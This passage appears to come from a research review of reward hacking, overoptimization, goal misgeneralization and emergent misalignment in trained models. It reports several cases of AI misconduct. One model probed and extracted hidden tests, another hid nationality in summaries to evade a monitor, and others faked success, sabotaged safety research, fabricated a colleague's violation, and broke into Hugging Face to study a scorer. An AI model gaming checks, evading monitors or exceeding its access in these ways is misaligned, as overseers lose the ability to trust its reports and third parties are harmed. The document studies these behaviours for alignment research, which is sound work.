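*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar over-optimisation in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that models can also exploit other features.

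Gao and colleagues treated their formula for the best-of-n distance as exact, but *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives it as an upper bound. For example, the distance is zero for a model that always writes the same answer, however large n is.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has a true quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting model can't exceed

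σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The second limit exists because the data covers so few answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the developer has learned nothing about any others. The model can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

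The ceiling is about 4.5σ with 10,000 relevant comparisons (pM) and about 5.4σ with a million, so a hundred times as much data raises it by only 21%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. For 10,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is about 9.9, so allowing a divergence much above 10 can't raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, their formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true score, while one that grew with the square root of M explained 80.3%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data strongly support slow growth but barely distinguish their formula from a plain logarithm. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the preferences.

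They again used a model in place of human raters, though, and they selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written instead of training a new model by reinforcement learning. Their results therefore support the idea that limited data limits the gain, but don't show what a model might find by searching far outside those answers.

### Almost any proxy can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

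They give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot has to pick a definite set of rooms rather than choose at random. Any plan that scores higher than another on this proxy is at least as good for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner.

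Even the better proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic only if it lands heads. On average, this earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen earns no proxy reward but is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that switched from cleaning the kitchen to tossing the coin would earn more reward but be worth half as much to the owner.

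Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can freely make small changes to the probabilities of its actions, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This holds even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it leaves the ranking unchanged, but for the same reason it can't simplify the goal.

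The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The result is different for an agent limited to a finite list of policies, like the robot without the coin. Some useful unhackable proxy always exists for such an agent, as long as the policies differ in what they do. Language models are more like the robot with the coin, because they choose their words by probability.

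This standard is very strict. A reward for clean dishes would be hackable simply because a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would do immense good but earn no reward. But a robot is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change while learning to wash dishes, so the reward might still work well. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking.

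*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some starting policy, and a policy counts as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it worse than that starting policy. On the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.1, moving from d = 5 to d = 8 lowers the true score from 2.5 to 1.6. If the proxy score rises over the same range, the proxy is hackable under the strict definition, but under the looser one there is no reward hacking until d passes 10. The looser definition is more useful for judging whether training helped at all, but a developer relying on it would miss the loss of more than a third of the possible gain at d = 8.

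### Should a model get marks for its working?

Process rewards could make learning faster by showing where a solution went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported encouraging results using people's labels for individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites this work as evidence that step-level supervision can improve reasoning. However, Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so that model had no chance to learn to write bad solutions that scored well.

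DeepSeek tried learned process rewards early in its work on R1 but gave them up, partly because of the risk of reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a learned scorer becomes easier to exploit as training continues. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the other reasons: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and retraining the scorer to keep up would have complicated the process.

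According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek used rule-based rewards until the model could reason well, then added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety in the last stage. DeepSeek had little choice but to use a learned reward for helpfulness, because no simple rule can check whether an answer is helpful.

These results are compatible, since a scorer can be accurate enough to choose among a few thousand solutions and still fail when a model trains on its scores for weeks. Recent methods therefore try to keep the extra information from process rewards while using the final result to limit the effect of scoring errors. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the problem that step scores can reward fluent solutions that end in the wrong answer. Its method corrects for the scorer's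 general bias towards such solutions. For example, if two wrong solutions have step scores of 0.9 and 0.7, subtracting their average leaves +0.1 and −0.1. The model still learns which was better, but wrong solutions get no net reward from their step scores. The method improved accuracy on several sets of mathematics problems, and further tests suggested that the correction, not just the added step scores, was responsible.

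Another method, Posterior GRPO, rewards good reasoning about a program only if the finished program is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) also combines rewards for outcomes with rewards for reasoning steps, on the grounds that outcome checks are reliable when the verifier is trustworthy, whereas step scorers are learned models that can be biased. All of these methods need a result that someone can check, so they help far more with mathematics and programming than with financial advice.

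Outcome rewards can also improve a model's ability to check steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge whether solutions are correct and rewards it only when its final verdict is right. Models that check the steps carefully tend to reach the right verdict, so the training also makes them better at checking individual steps, without anyone labeling those steps.

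Getting dense rewards from sparse ones is harder outside a computer. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that a robot can't repeatedly return to the same point to try different continuations. For example, nobody can restore a kitchen to exactly how it was before the robot dropped something. The paper proposes a way to learn step rewards from successful attempts without such restarts.

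### Checks that pass bad work

These hybrid methods can be no more reliable than their final check. DeepSeek's method, for example, gives a wrong program that passes the tests as much credit as a correct one. Suppose the tests pass every correct program and 1% of incorrect ones. If a model writes correct programs half the time, only about 1% of the programs that pass are wrong. If it writes correct programs 1% of the time, about half are. The same tests therefore work well as a reward on easy tasks but poorly on hard ones, where developers most need the model to improve.

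Real tests are often worse than this. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of software tasks for measuring AI models. OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and described the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the problems and solutions had also appeared in models' training data.

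OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human oversight found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, some instructions omitted necessary requirements or were misleading, and some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found this last fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the automated review found it in 4.1%.

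The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must also have passed broken tasks amounting to at least about 10% of the whole set. It might have passed them by guessing unstated requirements, writing incomplete fixes that the tests missed, or remembering the solutions.

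If a test is so strict that it fails every attempt, a model trained with a method like DeepSeek's learns nothing from that task, whereas a test that is too weak rewards incomplete work. So a developer who wants the reward to reflect the intended outcome should probably worry more about weak tests, even where strict ones are more common.

A model can also interfere with the check. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that it can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. For example, the model hid code in its early submissions on one task to find out about secret tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that showed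 the expected answer.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 a figure of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. But the figure could be too low, because the model might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and excluding those attempts removes several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do.

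METR was measuring a finished model, but a training reward based on the same automatic checks, with no one looking for cheating, would have scored these attempts as successes. The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, which shows how much the result can depend on cheating that the tests don't record.

### Stopping early, refreshing and combining

The simplest remedy for over-optimisation is to stop training before the true score falls. Developers also often reduce the reward as the model moves further from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. For a given divergence from the starting model, it raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the true score. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

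A developer who limits divergence still has to choose the limit. The proxy score can't show where to set it, because the score keeps rising after the true outcome has peaked, so someone has to measure the true outcome occasionally. The same was true of the simulated animals of Singh and colleagues, where only fitness could show which thirst penalty was best. A limit also can't correct a reward that was wrong from the start. If raters prefer flattery, a model kept close to its starting point will still flatter them, though less than it would without the limit.

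Developers can also refresh the reward model by collecting new comparisons on the answers that the language model now writes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If a model covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each round, the true score should rise by

βd log k

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round that reaches d = 7.39 gains nothing overall. Four equal rounds covering the same total distance would gain about 5.1, nearly four times the best possible gain from one round. This prediction assumes that every round follows the same curve and that the distances add up. The formula must fail at some point, because otherwise endless refreshing would bring endless improvement. Refreshing doesn't help with the random errors that slow the initial gains.

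*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes PRIME, a method that derives process rewards for each step from whether the final answer is correct, and keeps updating its reward model on the language model's latest attempts. This avoids having to label each step, but any mistakes in checking the final answer carry over into the updates. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method for correcting a proxy with feedback meets the looser standard from *Correlated Proxies*. Under the method's assumptions, optimising the repaired reward can't produce a policy worse than the one the developer started with.

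Combining several reward models helps when they make different mistakes. An answer that one model scores too highly may get a lower score from the others, so a developer can average the scores or use the lowest. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that such combinations reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models often share the same errors. For example, if every reward model learned from raters who liked long answers, combining their scores won't remove the bias toward long answers.

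### Approving a step without waiting for the result

None of these methods deals directly with a model that uses one action to corrupt the reward for a later one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for this problem, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards as well as its immediate one, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval.

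The overseer judges how useful an action is likely to be later, without waiting to see what happens. A model can therefore learn to plan ahead where the overseer understands the plan, but it gets no extra reward if a trick it sets up succeeds several steps later.

In one of the experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An automated judge rewarded tests for being correct but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. Both versions used the same rewards, but MONA didn't credit the test-writing step with the reward for passing.

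In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities made little difference to its performance.

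Approval has to be independent of results for this to work. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model complete each task and used the result as the approval, the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Some process rewards similarly score a step by how often it leads to the right answer. Such scores can work well in mathematics, where a model can't change the answer key, but they are riskier in tasks where an early step can affect how the result looks.

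To deal with an unreliable reward, DeepSeek relied on the result rather than a judge's opinion of each step, while MONA does the opposite. DeepSeek's approach makes sense when the model can't influence how the result is checked. MONA's makes sense when the model can influence the check and the judge understands what a good step looks like.

MONA can't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues think developers will usually find such tricks easier to detect than hacks that take several steps. They also say that MONA may make a model less capable. For example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once made a winning move that experts first took for a mistake, and an overseer would probably not have approved it.

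For these reasons, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol used early submissions to learn about secret tests, which looks like the kind of multi-step trick that MONA is meant to prevent. But METR observed this during an evaluation, and nobody has shown that training with MONA would have prevented it.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested what happens when the approval comes from a learned model. It used the simplest of the original environments, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original data, agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while those with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned approval, agents also never cheated, but did the task properly only 11.9% of the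 time.

This may mostly reflect how little training the agents had. Heath trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he attributes their poor performance to under-training. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn how to cheat, so a longer run might produce more successes without cheating, or it might bring the cheating back.

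## What do AI systems come to pursue when trained on rewards?

When a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a test, the first link has failed, but we can't tell from this alone what the model has learned to pursue. It may pursue high scores wherever something judges its work, or it may have learned a trick that it uses only on programming tests. A model that pursues high scores could cause trouble in situations its developers never considered, while one that learned only the trick would mostly cause trouble where the trick works.

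### Four possible results of training

A model that is rewarded when its programs pass tests might come to pursue working software, approval from whatever grades it, or something that usually accompanied the reward, such as code that looks finished. Or it might have no overall aim, only different habits in different settings.

These models behave alike while the tests are thorough, but not in other conditions:

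| What the model pursues | If it could fool the test | If nobody will test the program |
|---|---|---|
| Working software | Writes a working program anyway | Writes a working program |
| The grader's approval | Fools the test | Looks for another judge, or makes little effort |
| Code that looks finished | Writes neat code that may not work | Does the same |
| Habits tied to settings | Fools it if it resembles tests from training | Depends on what the task resembles |

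### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places after training, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran skilfully to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

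The agents often hit the coin by accident, however. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while one that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent ran on past coins it had missed, so the first figure alone could wrongly suggest that it was seeking the coin and often failing.

The agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got that far, so it had apparently learned to move right. But these agents also contain a *critic*, a part that forecasts future reward and guides learning. Its forecast was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. Two parts of the same agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin,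 so there is no single answer to what the agent wants, even for one this small.

In another game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because collecting keys was a less sparse goal than opening chests.

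Biases in the learning method also affect what an agent comes to pursue. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape, but it went to the gem 89% of the time.

The agents made far fewer mistakes when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of their training levels. If an agent that always runs right hits a randomly placed coin 55.5% of the time, it earns the reward in about 99.1% of these levels (98% + 2% × 55.5%). An equally skilled agent that looks for the coin earns the reward in all of them. This difference of less than one percentage point was apparently enough to change what the agents pursued.

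*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level during training was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, agents kept relying on its usual location until the cheese could appear in a fairly large area. Developers therefore can't assume that a little variety in training will always be enough.

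Langosco and colleagues also proposed a test for telling a wrong goal from a mere habit. It compares how probable the agent's path τ would be if the agent were pursuing some goal, p_agt(τ), with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed routine, p_dev(τ). An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid world, researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path: that it was pursuing a goal, or that it was following a routine. When an agent headed for the place where its goal used to be, its path was about 8 million times more probable if it was pursuing a goal. When an agent that had memorised one route started from a new square and got stuck, its path was about 20 times more probable if it was following a routine. But the calculation has to cover every goal the agent might have, which is impractical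 for a language model, so researchers have to judge a language model's goals from how it behaves in situations they choose.

### Does the reward become the goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that a well-trained reinforcement learning agent does not necessarily want reward, even though textbooks often describe the training as teaching it to maximise reward. For example, someone who goes out for pizza may be thinking about seeing friends, or that the pizza shop is nearby. The pleasure of eating strengthens the thoughts that led to the first bite, so it makes the person care more about pleasure itself only if thoughts of pleasure were among them.

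Turner then imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was doing to recognise and pick up trash. Turner argues that if the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it would have little reason to, because its training has given it reasons to clear up trash. A clever robot would also realise that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and then the trash would not get picked up.

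Turner argues that when training selects the agents that get the most reward, it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects just as much as earning reward. Natural selection likewise favoured fitness without making people want it. Some learning methods provably find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner thinks these proofs have little bearing on real agents, which can't try everything. Someone who never takes a drug won't become addicted to it, however rewarding it might be.

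Turner allowed for exceptions, and two of them apply to today's language models. The first is an agent trained on very varied tasks. A habit that helps only with mazes gets stronger only in mazes, but thinking about reward could help with both mazes and sonnets, so training on either could strengthen it. The second is a language model that learned from text before reinforcement learning, a case Turner said he hadn't yet analysed. Such a model has already learned about rewards and graders, so it could think about them during reinforcement learning, and training could strengthen those thoughts.

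The main argument for expecting capable models to pursue the grader's approval is that predicting what the grader will accept helps on every training task. Developers train a model on many kinds of task, and what counts as good work varies between them, but something always grades the result.

Faulty tests add to this advantage. Suppose honest work passes the tests on 60% of tasks, and a model could fool the tests on a tenth of the remaining 40%. A model that cheats whenever honest work fails would pass 64%. That four-point gain is more than four times the difference that redirected the CoinRun agents. The same process that taught those agents to look for the coin could teach a language model to look for the grader. But a model could gain the same four points by learning tricks for particular tests, so this doesn't show which of the two it will learn.

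The argument resumed as language models began to cheat more often. One critic said that Claude, Anthropic's model, hacks its rewards because it optimises reward. Turner replied that "reward hacking" refers to two things. A model can find an unintended way to pass, for instance by writing the expected answers into its program, or it can try to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the code that calculates it. He says that nearly all the cheating seen so far is the first kind. In one Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model towards rewriting its own reward, the model did so in well under 1% of trials.

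Turner now thinks a reward-seeking model is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned about reward from text, including stories about AIs that pursue it. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task and tampers with the reward to get it. That prediction could come true even if the people worried about grader-seeking are right, because a model could fall well short of that description and still mainly pursue its grader's approval.

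### Permission to cheat

Training on a narrow task can have surprisingly broad effects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes earlier work in which training a model to write insecure code without warning the user also led it to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. However, that model learned to write insecure code by imitating examples, so a model that discovers cheating through reward might learn something else.

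In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of this, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, the Anthropic team first told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program before any test could fail. They did this either in the model's instructions or by training it on invented articles about the tricks. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its real products, where the tricks worked.

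The model learned to cheat, and its misconduct spread well beyond programming. It cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims. With *inoculation prompting*, in which the instructions during training say that the cheating is acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly didn't develop the wider misconduct.

Both versions of the model earned reward for the same tricks, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. Turner's account suggests that a model has to disregard what people want to cheat against its instructions, and that the reward may strengthen this disregard, whereas a model with permission can cheat while still following its instructions. This is only one interpretation, because nobody observed which computations the reward strengthened.

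Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four models that anyone can download. Most of them learned to cheat, but their wider misconduct varied from test to test. In one test, a model could fabricate a violation by a human colleague to expand its role. Two copies of the same small model, whose training differed only in its random starting conditions, did this 65% and 39% of the time. Both misbehaved in at most 10% of cases in each of the other tests.

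Golechha and colleagues' results on permission were less clear than Anthropic's. A reader pointed out that a prompt asking the model to hack produced the most misconduct on average, contrary to Anthropic's finding. The team agreed that misconduct was too rare, and the margins of error too wide, to conclude much from this.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect of permission. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misconduct, where higher is worse. Models that had permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

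In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning to cheat did not lead to wider misconduct. They let two models discover ways to cheat for themselves in a wide range of coding tasks. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. In some tasks it replaced a basic system program with a fake that always reported success. But neither model became more likely to sabotage research or help malicious users. When the researchers forbade cheating in the strongest terms partway through training, the cheating dropped briefly and then returned, still without wider misconduct.

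| Study | How models found out about the tricks | Wider misconduct | Effect of permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Instructions or invented articles | Strong and consistent | Largely prevented it |
| Golechha and colleagues | Instructions or invented articles | Patchy | Unclear |
| Jose and Stastny | Instructions | Clear | Prevented it |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | By trial and error | Almost none | Not reported |

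The pattern suggests that how a model is first exposed to cheating matters. Yudelson and Ivanov think articles about reward hacking may teach a model to treat it as a single trait associated with malicious characters. A model that discovers tricks by itself might never make that connection. They also consider whether their models were simply resistant to misalignment, but both became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on bad examples. The reward-hacking training may also have been too short or too weak, so their explanation remains a guess.

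### Looking for the grader

Yudelson and Ivanov also tested whether their models had learned to seek reward in general. After training, the models cheated much more on new coding tasks, and on other tasks where it was fairly obvious how the score worked. They were worse at exploiting the score when they had to investigate how it worked. In one maze task, a model could search the computer for the file that calculated its reward. It usually didn't look, but the few times it found the file, it exploited what it found.

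Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. They argue that a general desire for reward should have raised cheating fairly evenly wherever cheating could earn reward. This is reasonable, but a model could want reward and be bad at finding ways to get it. The training also slightly penalised long answers, which may have discouraged the models from exploring. It would help to tell a model exactly how it is scored in many unfamiliar settings, including ones far from programming. If it still cheated only where the task resembled its training, a failure to work out the scoring could no longer be the reason.

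More capable models do sometimes investigate how they are scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for the research groups METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it.

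That is weak evidence about what the agents valued, though it sounds like grader-seeking. The investigators inferred the motive from the agents' written reasoning, and to read it they relied heavily on another AI model that made mistakes. They couldn't question the main model involved, and their work didn't cover how its training had produced this behaviour. Greenblatt mentions other reasons agents gave for joining in, such as finding solutions to particular tasks.

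Many of the agents also had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. An agent that wanted only to finish its assignment would have had good reason to find out what counted as finishing. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer, which is hard to explain as a desire for their own reward. When an agent writes that it wants a higher score, it may value the score, want it for some other purpose, or be repeating how people write about AI.

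### Variety that separates goals

Placing the coin at random during training is the best-tested remedy for a wrong goal. It worked because an agent that just ran right could miss the coin and lose the reward. The agents then went for coins in places they hadn't seen in training, which is some evidence that what they pursued had changed, and not only how they behaved under test. But the researchers already knew which wrong goal they had to rule out. If every coin in training had also been yellow, the same agents might have failed when they first met a blue one.

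Adding good examples to bad ones is much less reliable. Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

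They found the same with insecure code. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests, but 25% of the time when they asked it to format its answer as Python code. Reducing the insecure code to 20% of the mixture lowered the rate only to 22.3%. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations could also still misbehave when given coding cues.

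In the recipe experiment, a model that poisoned only fish dishes would have matched every example. Adding safe fish recipes might have corrected it, but adding more recipes for harmless cakes and salads couldn't have. A developer who doesn't know what the model has connected with the bad behaviour won't know which examples to add, and ordinary tests may not reveal the problem.

### Changing the instructions

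Inoculation prompting is easy to apply and worked well in two of the studies, but it is less clear whether it changes a model's motives. Dubiński and colleagues used it while training models on examples of bad behaviour, and the models then did well on standard tests. The misconduct came back, though, when a prompt resembled the one that had permitted it in training, sometimes even if the new prompt meant the opposite. This still happened, but less, when models learned from answers they had written themselves or from examples that included reasoning. These experiments trained models by imitation, so they don't establish what happens when a model learns to cheat through reward.

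*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar split in two small models that learned to tamper with an arithmetic test. Their training instructions included a sentence saying that the test would pass if the model made no errors. The models cheated nearly 100% of the time when the instructions included that sentence, and almost never when it was removed. The paper presents this as evidence that the models hadn't deeply internalised the cheating. Users who never write anything like that sentence should therefore see little cheating, but users who do could still trigger it.

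Jose and Stastny tried to give a model the permission in advance, as a belief, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix faults. The method seemed to work, since the model praised reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after they used reinforcement learning to train it to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than those of every model that had not been trained on the documents. With four runs in one group and five in the other, chance alone would separate the groups this completely about once in 126 times.

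In a further experiment, models that had read documents linking reward hacking with particular ethical views did express those views after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. The models appeared to accept what they read in both experiments, so asking a model what it believes is a poor way to predict how further training will change it.

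### Learning goals by imitation

In the comments on Pope's essay, Belrose proposed that AI systems could learn long-range goals by imitating human thinking, but she offered no experimental results. The closest evidence here is mixed. Imitating documents changed what Jose and Stastny's model said about cheating but didn't control what it learned next. Jose and Stastny also cite Korbak and colleagues, who gave models extra training on documents about good behaviour and found that the effects often faded with further training and didn't carry over to more realistic tests.

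Those models learned from documents that state conclusions, whereas Belrose wants models to learn the reasoning behind them. This could make a difference, since examples with reasoning reduced hidden misconduct in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

To test the proposal, a developer could train a model to imitate texts that reason about distant outcomes, then reward it for months on tasks where short-term results score better. The developer would then have the model choose between a higher score and a better outcome decades away, in settings very different from those texts. If the model gave up the higher score only when the question sounded like an essay on the future, it would have learned how people write about such goals without adopting them.
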